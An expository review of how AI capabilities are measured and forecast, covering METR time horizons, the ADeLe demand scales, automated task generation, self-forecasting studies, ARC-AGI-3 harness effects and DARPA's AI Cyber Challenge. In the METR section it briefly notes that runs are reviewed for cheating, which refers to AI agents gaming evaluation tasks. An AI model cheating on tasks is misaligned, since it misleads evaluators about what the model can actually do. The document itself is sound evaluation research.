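The curve's shape affects the estimates mostly through the short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and the logistic curve treats those failures as nearly impossible. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 50% horizon fell despite the strictly better record because the new fitted curve was steeper and dropped sooner on long tasks. METR also compared curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best one gave every model the same slope, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

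The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that four in five individual completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. This is another case of the winner's curse, and it probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

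METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the suite was nearly saturated and needed longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its web page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no later model by early September. METR has people review suspicious runs, because counting a cheated task as a success would lengthen the horizon.

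The long-run trend is better supported than the latest figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the current task suite with the smaller one it replaced. Over the full series, which begins in 2019, horizons doubled about every 196 days on both suites. For models since 2023, the estimate changed from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that current measurements are very noisy, but points out that the evidence for exponential growth also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets. The commenter adds that measuring difficulty by the logarithm of time is a choice, and that part of the neat trend may depend on it.

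### Scales for 18 kinds of demand

GPT-5's mixed record on tasks of similar length suggests that one scale isn't enough. One solution is to define difficulty by models' results, as NIST did when it estimated how hard science questions were for 22 language models. Such estimates depend on which models were tested, and an evaluator can't estimate a new task's difficulty this way until some models have tried it.

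Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate what each task requires before any model attempts it. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much material it contains. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

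Each scale has a written guide that describes every level and gives three example questions for each level. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, level 1 on the knowledge scales is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is what they learn in high school, and level 5 is what they learn in graduate study or beyond. A language model rates questions using the guides, and people checked its ratings on a subset of questions. Zhou and colleagues used the model to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

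One example is a well-known psychology test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten simple sums, marked right only if all ten are correct, would rate higher than one sum on volume but the same on quantitative reasoning. Rating volume separately distinguishes a test that needs more ability from one that only gives the system more chances to make a mistake.

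To measure a model, Zhou and colleagues plot its success against the level of demand on each of the 18 scales. Microsoft helped develop the method, and its account, *ADeLe*, defines the model's score for an ability as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. The 18 scores make up the model's profile. In a simplified example with four abilities, a system with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It should fail because the task requires 4 on the second ability and the system scores only 2. The evaluator can test this explanation by writing a version of the task that lowers only the second demand.

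Reading the profile this way assumes that the scales are reasonably separate. If questions that need more reasoning also tend to need more knowledge, the reasoning curve will fall partly because the model lacks knowledge, much as distant rewards in the arena tended to be behind the agent. Zhou and colleagues found moderate correlations between their scales, so the questions partly separate them, though less than a set of matched versions would.

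The researchers train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict success from a task's ratings. Microsoft reports that the assessor was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that passes 80% of tasks. More persuasively, Zhou and colleagues found that assessors using the ratings made better predictions than assessors using the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

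The ratings also help explain why people disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Many benchmarks cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so each one shows a small part of the curve.

### A portfolio of task features

ADeLe describes a task by the abilities it requires, but practical features may also affect difficulty. Two jobs can each take a person four hours even though one has clear instructions and an automatic check, while the other has vague goals and a client who has to approve the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its own tasks are mostly tidy because software has to score them.

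Suppose an agent passes 70% of tidy four-hour tasks and 30% of messy ones. Its success rate is 62% on a suite that is 80% tidy, but it would be 38% in an office where 80% of the work is messy. In this example, the mix matters because human time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard.

In 2026 some researchers proposed recording several features of each task, including how long a person takes with and without AI, the cost in wages and computing, what a customer would pay for the result, and how much information people had to give the AI during the task. Evaluators could then check which features predict success, and examine the tasks with the worst predictions to find out what feature is missing.

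Under the proposal, a useful feature must be measurable before any AI system can do the task, people must be able to understand it, and its relationship to progress over time must be stable. It should also explain most of what makes a task hard. A plausible feature can fail this last requirement. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount each client paid had little to do with how hard the job was.

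The researchers favour the combined cost of human and AI labour as the main replacement for human time. Skilled programmers are increasingly unwilling to spend days on a task without AI, so it is getting harder to time them working unaided. The cost measure lets them work as they normally would and adds their wages to the price of the computing they use. It also counts an expert's hour as more than a beginner's. But AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so a task's cost falls even if the task stays the same. The researchers therefore suggest keeping a separate set of tasks and costs for each period.

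A portfolio is also harder to interpret than a time horizon. Most people have an idea of how much work takes an afternoon, but nobody has a similar feel for a list of eight numbers. With eight features and only a few dozen long tasks, an evaluator could also easily find a combination that fits the existing results by chance but doesn't predict the next model's results.

### Letting a computer choose the next task

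Rating, timing and running tasks are all slow. Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE) automates much of the process. A language model divides a subject into narrow capabilities, writes problems for each, solves them and checks the solutions. In mathematics it produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks, which covered 94% of the mathematical skills in a list based on Wikipedia.

ACE then saves effort by testing only some of the capabilities. It places all of them on a map where similar ones are close together, and estimates the model's score on an untested capability from the scores of its neighbours. The estimate is less certain in parts of the map with few results. One rule for choosing the next test is to pick the capability with the most uncertain estimate. Another is to pick the one whose result would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. In an experiment with OpenAI's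 o3-mini and 78 capabilities, both rules reduced the error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

ACE tested fewer than half of the capabilities and estimated the results of testing them all with a typical error of at most 0.01. This works if neighbouring capabilities on the map have similar scores. Wu and colleagues similarly concluded, in their work on finite tests, that a shared pool of tests saves effort only if the sources overlap. On a jagged frontier, a model may be good at one kind of integral and bad at the one next to it, and a method that skips the second will overestimate the model.

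ACE estimates scores across a subject but doesn't necessarily look for the level at which the model begins to fail. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, look for clear successes and failures. One model, the "scientist", invents a family of tasks and writes the code to run and score them. It makes the tasks harder or easier depending on how the tested model does, and discards ideas that are too similar to earlier ones. The program records a capability if the tested model consistently passes and a "failure mode" if it consistently fails.

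With GPT-4o as both the scientist and the tested model, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at a cost of about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new variant of a famous logic puzzle with 17 clues but, as few people would have predicted, answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4.

### The blind spots of a model that writes its own test

A language model that writes test tasks may overlook the situations it handles badly. The problem is worst when the same model writes, takes and marks the test. Lu and colleagues asked human reviewers to check the results, and the reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic marks, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false passes and missed passes) of 0.86. But the automatic judge was slightly too lenient, and agreement was weaker on very difficult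 tasks.

Grading errors on difficult tasks do the most damage when the aim is to locate a boundary. Suppose a model truly passes 20% of the tasks at some level, and the judge accepts all its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. The recorded success rate will be 40%, and the boundary will seem higher than it is. The checking step can also remove hard tasks. People who inspected 180 of ACE's mathematics problems found that the automatic check had accepted only one wrong solution but rejected 14 correct ones. If the check rejects correct solutions more often on hard problems than on easy ones, the test will be easier than its designers intended.

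These methods are useful despite the objection. GPT-4o wrote tasks that it could not do, including the short calculation, because writing a problem and a program to check the answer is often easier than solving the problem. Such methods can therefore reveal weaknesses within the kinds of task the model writes, but they are much less able to reveal that a kind of task is missing.

ACE's comparison with Wikipedia is a partial check, since the list came from people, but it covers only topics, not the ways a question can be worded or presented. Evaluators could also have different models write tasks and count the failures they find in common. If one writer finds 60 kinds of failure, another finds 50, and 30 of them are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. This assumes the two writers search independently. Models trained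 on much of the same text probably miss the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Failures that ordinary users report, like those that inspired Humanity's First Exam, come from a more independent source.

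## How well success and failure can be predicted

The value of a test that uses tasks expected to succeed and tasks expected to fail depends on how accurate those forecasts are. Researchers have tested forecasts by ordinary people, by AI models about themselves, by statistical programs and by panels of experts.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they assign match how often the system passes. They discriminate well if they assign higher probabilities to the tasks the system passes than to the tasks it fails. A forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other.

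Suppose a system will pass five of ten tasks. Ana gives every task a 50% chance of success. Ben gives 90% to the five tasks the system passes and 70% to the five it fails. Chloe gives 80% to five tasks, of which the system passes four, and 20% to the other five, of which it passes one.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Discrimination (AUROC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
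| Ben | 80% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Chloe | 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 |

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen task the system passes than to a randomly chosen task it fails, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5. Evaluators make a similar judgment in a paired-task design, where they have to say which of two tasks is harder for the system.

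The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the system passes and 0.81 if it fails. As with scoring by surprise, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so one very confident mistake affects the average less than it does when surprise is measured in bits.

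Ana and Ben have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose an easy task and a hard one. Ben's problem is easier to fix, because anyone who has seen his record can learn to treat his 70% forecasts as likely failures.

### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change the forecast. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples across 79 kinds of task.

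For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their forecast. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. When they did generalise, they sometimes made mistakes. In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after several swaps. Respondents who saw this became more confident that the model could answer an almost identical question about another player on the team, but it got that question wrong.

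Vafa and colleagues argue that such mistakes can make a better model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. If the same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will be wrong a third of the time.

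The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker than the argument for it. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest when the imagined user relied on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, and lowest when the user required 99%. However, the eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The expectations were also predictions from a program trained on the survey, because the researchers had not asked people about these particular models.

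*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. An evaluator who expects this would underestimate how jagged a system's boundary is.

### Whether errors fall where people expect them

People could still make useful forecasts if AI systems mostly failed on tasks that look hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether they do in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. Survey participants estimated what percentage of people would fail each task, and the researchers used these estimates to rate its difficulty.

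Models generally did worse as this difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty helps to predict failure. But the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including the low ones. The main exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest tasks right in any of the five areas, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty.

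An evaluator in 2023 could therefore rank tasks fairly well by how hard they looked, but would have been wrong to give an easy-looking task a 99% chance of success. Newer models' failures were also harder to notice, because they were more often plausible wrong answers, whereas earlier models often produced obvious non-answers. In a second survey, participants frequently accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they recognized as difficult.

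These results are dated because Zhou and colleagues did not test models that reason at length or use tools. The everyday failures in Humanity's First Exam suggest that mistakes on easy tasks have become rarer but still happen. More recent evidence about people's predictions is less direct. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared one group's predictions of how long 24 tasks would take with the times another group needed. People expected AI help to make 18 of the tasks faster. The help saved an average of 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. The experiment measured time, so it cannot show whether people can now predict which answers an AI system will get right.

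### Asking the model

A model might be able to predict its own successes and failures better than its users can. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families 1,140 Python programming tasks. For each task, a model estimated its chance of success, then attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

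Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would pass from those they would fail. They were more like Ben than Ana in the example above, though much worse than Ben at telling the tasks apart. More capable models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude family became both less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart as its models became more capable.

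In a second experiment, a model saw nine job offers in a row. For each job it accepted, it earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose jobs that the model had an even chance of being able to do, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted half the jobs and completed 65% of those would earn about 15 cents per offer.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many jobs at first, but after a few failures it accepted only about half, and its earnings rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its choices and earned almost nothing. Even the models that learned to decline more jobs did not get much better at picking the right ones. On average, they still forecast success more than half the time, even after failing about half the jobs.

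Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve once a model had started work. They tested this on 499 longer software tasks, asking ten models for a new forecast after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that used extended reasoning forecast no better than the others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

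An evaluator who uses a model's predictions of its own success to choose tasks should pay more attention to how the predictions rank the tasks than to the probabilities themselves. If a model predicts an 85% chance of passing one task and a 60% chance of passing another, the second is probably harder for it. The 60% is not a good reason to expect success unless the evaluator has checked how often the model passes tasks it rates at 60%.

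### Signs of failure inside the model

A model's internal activity may predict failure better than the probability it reports. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on mathematics competition questions. They recorded each model's internal state just after it had read a question, before it began to reason, and trained simple classifiers to predict from that state whether the model would answer correctly. On questions held back from training, the classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time.

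This seems far better than the models' own forecasts in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks were different and the test may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues mixed questions from several competitions, some much harder than others, and the model solved half of the questions. A classifier could do well by recognising which questions came from a hard competition, without detecting anything about the model's limits. The researchers acknowledge that their signals may partly reflect question difficulty. A stricter test would use only questions that people find equally hard.

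The wording of a model's reasoning also helped predict whether its answer would be right. The final answer was wrong every time the reasoning expressed more doubt than confidence, and right 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, when it expressed more confidence than doubt. Using both kinds of signal to stop work on questions the model would probably fail cut the text it generated by 63% to 94%, with little loss of accuracy.

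### A competition to predict results

Statistical programs can forecast an AI system's results without asking the system or a person. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by AIMS, a research group at Stanford University, describes a contest the group set up for such programs in 2026. A program gets a benchmark question or task and a description of an AI system, and must give the probability that the system will succeed. The description covers the model, the harness and the amount of reasoning, so the same model in two harnesses counts as two systems.

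The benchmarks in the test are private and separate from those that teams use to train their programs. To measure how much evidence a program needs, AIMS runs it six times for each system and benchmark. The program sees none of the system's results on that benchmark the first time, and then 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. If Bₙ is the Brier score after n results, the final score is

0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

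Half the weight is on forecasts made with three results or fewer. A program that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Teams could submit programs until 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. No final ranking seems to be public yet, but one team, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* that it scored 0.188 in a single run, about 25% better than always answering 50%.

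Their program ignores the text of the question. It starts with m, the system's average success rate on other benchmarks, or a general average if it does not have enough data on that system. After seeing s successes in n results, its forecast is

(2m + s) / (2 + n)

The starting guess therefore counts as much as two results. If m is 50% and the system passed six of the seven tasks revealed so far, the forecast for every other task in that benchmark is 7/9, or 78%.

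Ergun and colleagues also tested the program on public data covering 79 combinations of system and benchmark. With no results from the new benchmark, its Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than always answering 50%. With 31 results, it was 0.174. The team had used more than 17 million past results to set the starting guesses, but the program did equally well overall when it always started from 50%. A few results from the new benchmark therefore improved this simple method's predictions more than the huge record from other benchmarks did.

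The program cannot choose tasks for a paired-task design, because it gives every task in a benchmark the same probability. After 31 results, its estimate of the system's average should be fairly accurate, so most of its remaining error comes from luck and from differences between tasks that its predictions leave out. Programs that read the task, or rate its demands as ADeLe does, could reduce the error from those differences.

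A model's average score on a whole benchmark is easier to predict than its result on a single task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a model's scores on five inexpensive benchmarks to predict its scores on others. Half the predictions were within 4.55 percentage points of the actual score. This works because many other models have already been tested on the same benchmarks, and models that do well on some tend to do well on others. The predictions are less reliable when few similar models have been tested, which is often the case for a new leading model.

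### Expert forecasts of benchmark results

Evaluators also need to know how long a forecast will remain true as AI systems improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects) to predict AI results. It compared many of these forecasts with what had happened by 2025.

The largest forecasting error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the surprise was 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. The experts had given probabilities between 21% and 44% to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%.

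In all four cases, AI systems did better than both groups thought likely. The four mistakes are related, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been wrong about all of them. But evaluators have to judge that pace when deciding how long an "expected to fail" label will last.

The forecasts covered the best system anyone would build over about three years. Forecasting what an existing system can do today should be easier, because an evaluator can try it on similar tasks first, as the designers of the Kleding case did. But people who know the technology well can still underestimate a current system. Most of the forecasters in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation underestimated the agents' engineering.

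### How soon an "expected to fail" label expires

A label that names a particular model, harness and computing budget does not go out of date when a better model comes out, but it can still have been wrong from the start. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* repeated a reading test that earlier researchers designed to be difficult for language models. The newer reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 got every question right. So did Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong answers instead of reading its written reply. An evaluator who looked only at its replies could have missed that it had enough information to pass.

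A label that refers to "current AI" does expire, and METR's doubling time for time horizons, about 131 days for models since 2023, allows a rough estimate of when. If D is the doubling time, β is the slope of the success curve and p is the chance of success when the evaluator writes the label, then the chance reaches 50% after

D × log₂((1 − p)/p) / β

The table uses the slopes of 1 and 0.6 from the earlier examples.

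| Chance of success when labelled | Time until 50%, slope 1 | Time until 50%, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 14 months | 23 months |
| 5% | 18 months | 30 months |
| 1% | 29 months | 48 months |

Humanity's Last Exam is a partial check on these figures. The best score rose from about 8% to 48% in the 13 months after the exam's launch. The formula with a slope of 1 gives about 15 months for a task that starts at 8%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the exam's score is an average over many questions and METR's scale is based mostly on software tasks.

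The estimate is most uncertain for individual tasks. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks of similar length suggests that a task with an unusual obstacle may remain unsolved for years after the date the table lists for an even chance of success. A new model may solve another task within weeks because it happens to be good at that kind of problem. Progress could also slow down or speed up.

The difference matters for a project as long as ARIA's. If "current AI" had a 20% chance of solving a problem in January, the chance could be close to 50% by September if the team switched to the newest language model. If the team kept the old model, the original forecast would still apply. An evaluator should therefore date each label, name the system it covers, and make a new forecast before using the task on a later system. Under the table's assumptions, a task labelled at 20% would need a new forecast within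 months, while one labelled at 1% could probably wait a year or more.

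## Prize competitions and grants for evaluation

An evaluator who labels a task "expected to fail" has often tried only a few models in one or two harnesses. A prize competition tests that label more rigorously by offering many teams money to complete the task. Grants and bounties for evaluation, by contrast, usually pay people to write difficult tasks.

### What a competition adds and what it leaves out

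Competition organisers usually give every team the same hidden tasks and announce the scoring rules in advance. Hiding the tasks makes it harder to prepare answers, and using common rules makes the results comparable. The results of ARIA's funded teams are not comparable in this way because the teams chose their own problems.

The number of teams matters too. Suppose each team has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a working method if one exists. One team's failure would then be very weak evidence that no such method exists. If 1,455 teams tried independently, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, so failure by all of them would be much stronger evidence. But real teams copy each other's ideas and work under the same limits, so 1,455 of them amount to far fewer independent attempts.

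A competition provides no evidence about systems that don't enter. The developer of a leading commercial model may stay out if the rules require entrants to publish their code or use very little computing. Teams also work on whatever earns points, so an ability that the rules don't reward may never show up. The winning score tends to overstate the winner's ability because luck helps decide who comes first, especially when there are few hidden tasks. Some contests measure other things. The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people for finding failures, and Stanford held a competition to predict results.

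### ARC Prize and its rule for choosing tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, started by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, runs yearly competitions on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

| Contest | Puzzles | Teams | Best score on hidden puzzles |
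|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24% |

No team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025.

Keeping the puzzles secret did not fully protect them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the code. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles can do well on hidden ones without having seen them.

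ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To discourage practice on similar games, the foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and mostly different in how they work. There are 25 public environments, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the contest.

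*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, describes every version of ARC-AGI as "easy for humans, hard for AI". For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each candidate environment. The foundation could use an environment only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. Otherwise, the developer had to revise it.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one solved it, not that a typical person could solve them all. An environment that only one person in five could solve would still pass this rule about 62% of the time. At least six people solved many of the environments, so most are probably easier than the rule requires.

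The rule for machines was that a program pressing buttons at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the foundation allowed more wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. This rule excludes games that can be won by chance but, unlike the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam, does not select tasks that particular models got wrong. The foundation used early trials of AI agents to guide the design, but the low scores at launch mostly reflected the models' limitations rather than how the tasks were selected.

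### The efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a system needs as well as whether it finishes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the score for that level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the number of people is even. The official scoring software uses this formula, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for such games. The formula printed in the foundation's paper has the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

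Squaring penalizes inefficiency more heavily. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the second system would score zero.

Later levels count more. In a five-level environment, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it had used twice as many actions, it would score 10%. But a system that completed all five levels using slightly more than three times as many actions as people would also score about 10%. An evaluator needs the results for each level to see that the first system got stuck at level 4 and the second completed every level inefficiently.

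### Limits on contest entries

The foundation tests commercial models separately from the contest. Contestants must publish their code to receive prize money, and their programs run under strict computing limits. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. That figure presumably applies to the older puzzles, since the ARC-AGI-3 contest set has only 55 environments. By comparison, one official test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $475 per environment.

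The contest therefore shows what cheap, open methods can do. Tufa Labs won a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025 with a score of 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The preview had only three hidden environments, too few for a reliable ranking. Tufa Labs placed first again in 2026, when ARC Prize awarded a $37,500 milestone prize for open-source entries. This time the team used a small open language model and treated each game as a programming problem.

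### Scores since the launch

The table shows official scores for commercial models that could carry forward only what they wrote down. The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and the Claude Opus 5 score comes from Strands Agents, which makes agent software.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
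| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A score of 0.5% is very low, about what a model would get if it completed the first of five levels at human efficiency in four of the 55 environments and scored zero in the other 51.

The best score then rose above 60% in about six months. By METR's trend, a task with a 0.5% chance of success would have taken about 33 months to reach a 50% chance. The comparison is loose, because an efficiency score is not a probability and can rise quickly once a model stops wasting actions. Still, anyone who labeled these games "expected to fail" based on the launch scores would have needed a new forecast by the summer.

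Failures in earlier contests have quickly become outdated. In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best travelled less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course.

### One model, two harnesses

Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses aimed at three public environments, and then tested them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. In a version of an environment called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another environment, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

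The foundation presents this as evidence that a harness built for known environments does not help in unfamiliar ones. The example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because TR87 is not one of the three environments the foundation names as targets. If the researchers had never seen TR87, their harness transferred to one new environment but not to another.

The two zeros without the harness had different causes. On TR87 the model lacked only a good way to use its history, while on BP35 it was missing something else as well. Testing only without the harness would have put both environments equally far beyond the model's limits. The model's success on TR87 with the harness also shows that its zero there was not caused by problems reading the screen or sending moves.

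A harness can also contain the answers. The foundation published one that scores 100% on every public environment by replaying recorded human moves. For this reason, its official leaderboard excludes results on the public set.

The second comparison, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, used hidden environments. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. These are four of the six settings that ARC Prize tested:

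| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Its failures in the Standard harness must have come mostly from losing track of its earlier work, since the same model could work out nearly all the games when it kept its reasoning. OpenAI had found something similar in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these two features, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

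The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter is more informative about whether GPT-6 Astra can solve these games at all, because success under one set of suitable conditions is enough to show a capability. The adapter is arguably also fairer for comparing the model with people, who could remember their reasoning between moves. Evaluators cannot directly compare scores from the two harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without explaining that they came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

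The adapter results also contradicted one of the foundation's forecasts, that AI systems would need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, leading models now tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. They remain expensive to run, at about $342 per environment for the 99.9% run, while the human testers earned about $13 per attempt and $5 for each game they solved.

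At launch, the foundation planned to publish official scores without any harness. It now reports scores with and without one, clearly labelled. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The answers to an ARC game are known because its designers wrote the rules. DARPA also used tasks with known answers in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, held in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the contest's design and results in *SoK*. Some of them were organisers or competitors, which gave them good access to the data but also a stake in the contest's reputation.

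The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs. These flaws were mostly written by hand and based on old ones, so that a language model could not simply recall them. Since the organisers knew where the flaws were, they could count the ones that every system missed.

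They also sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, eight true and five false. One finalist judged ten correctly and another nine, not much better than the eight a system would have got right by accepting every report.

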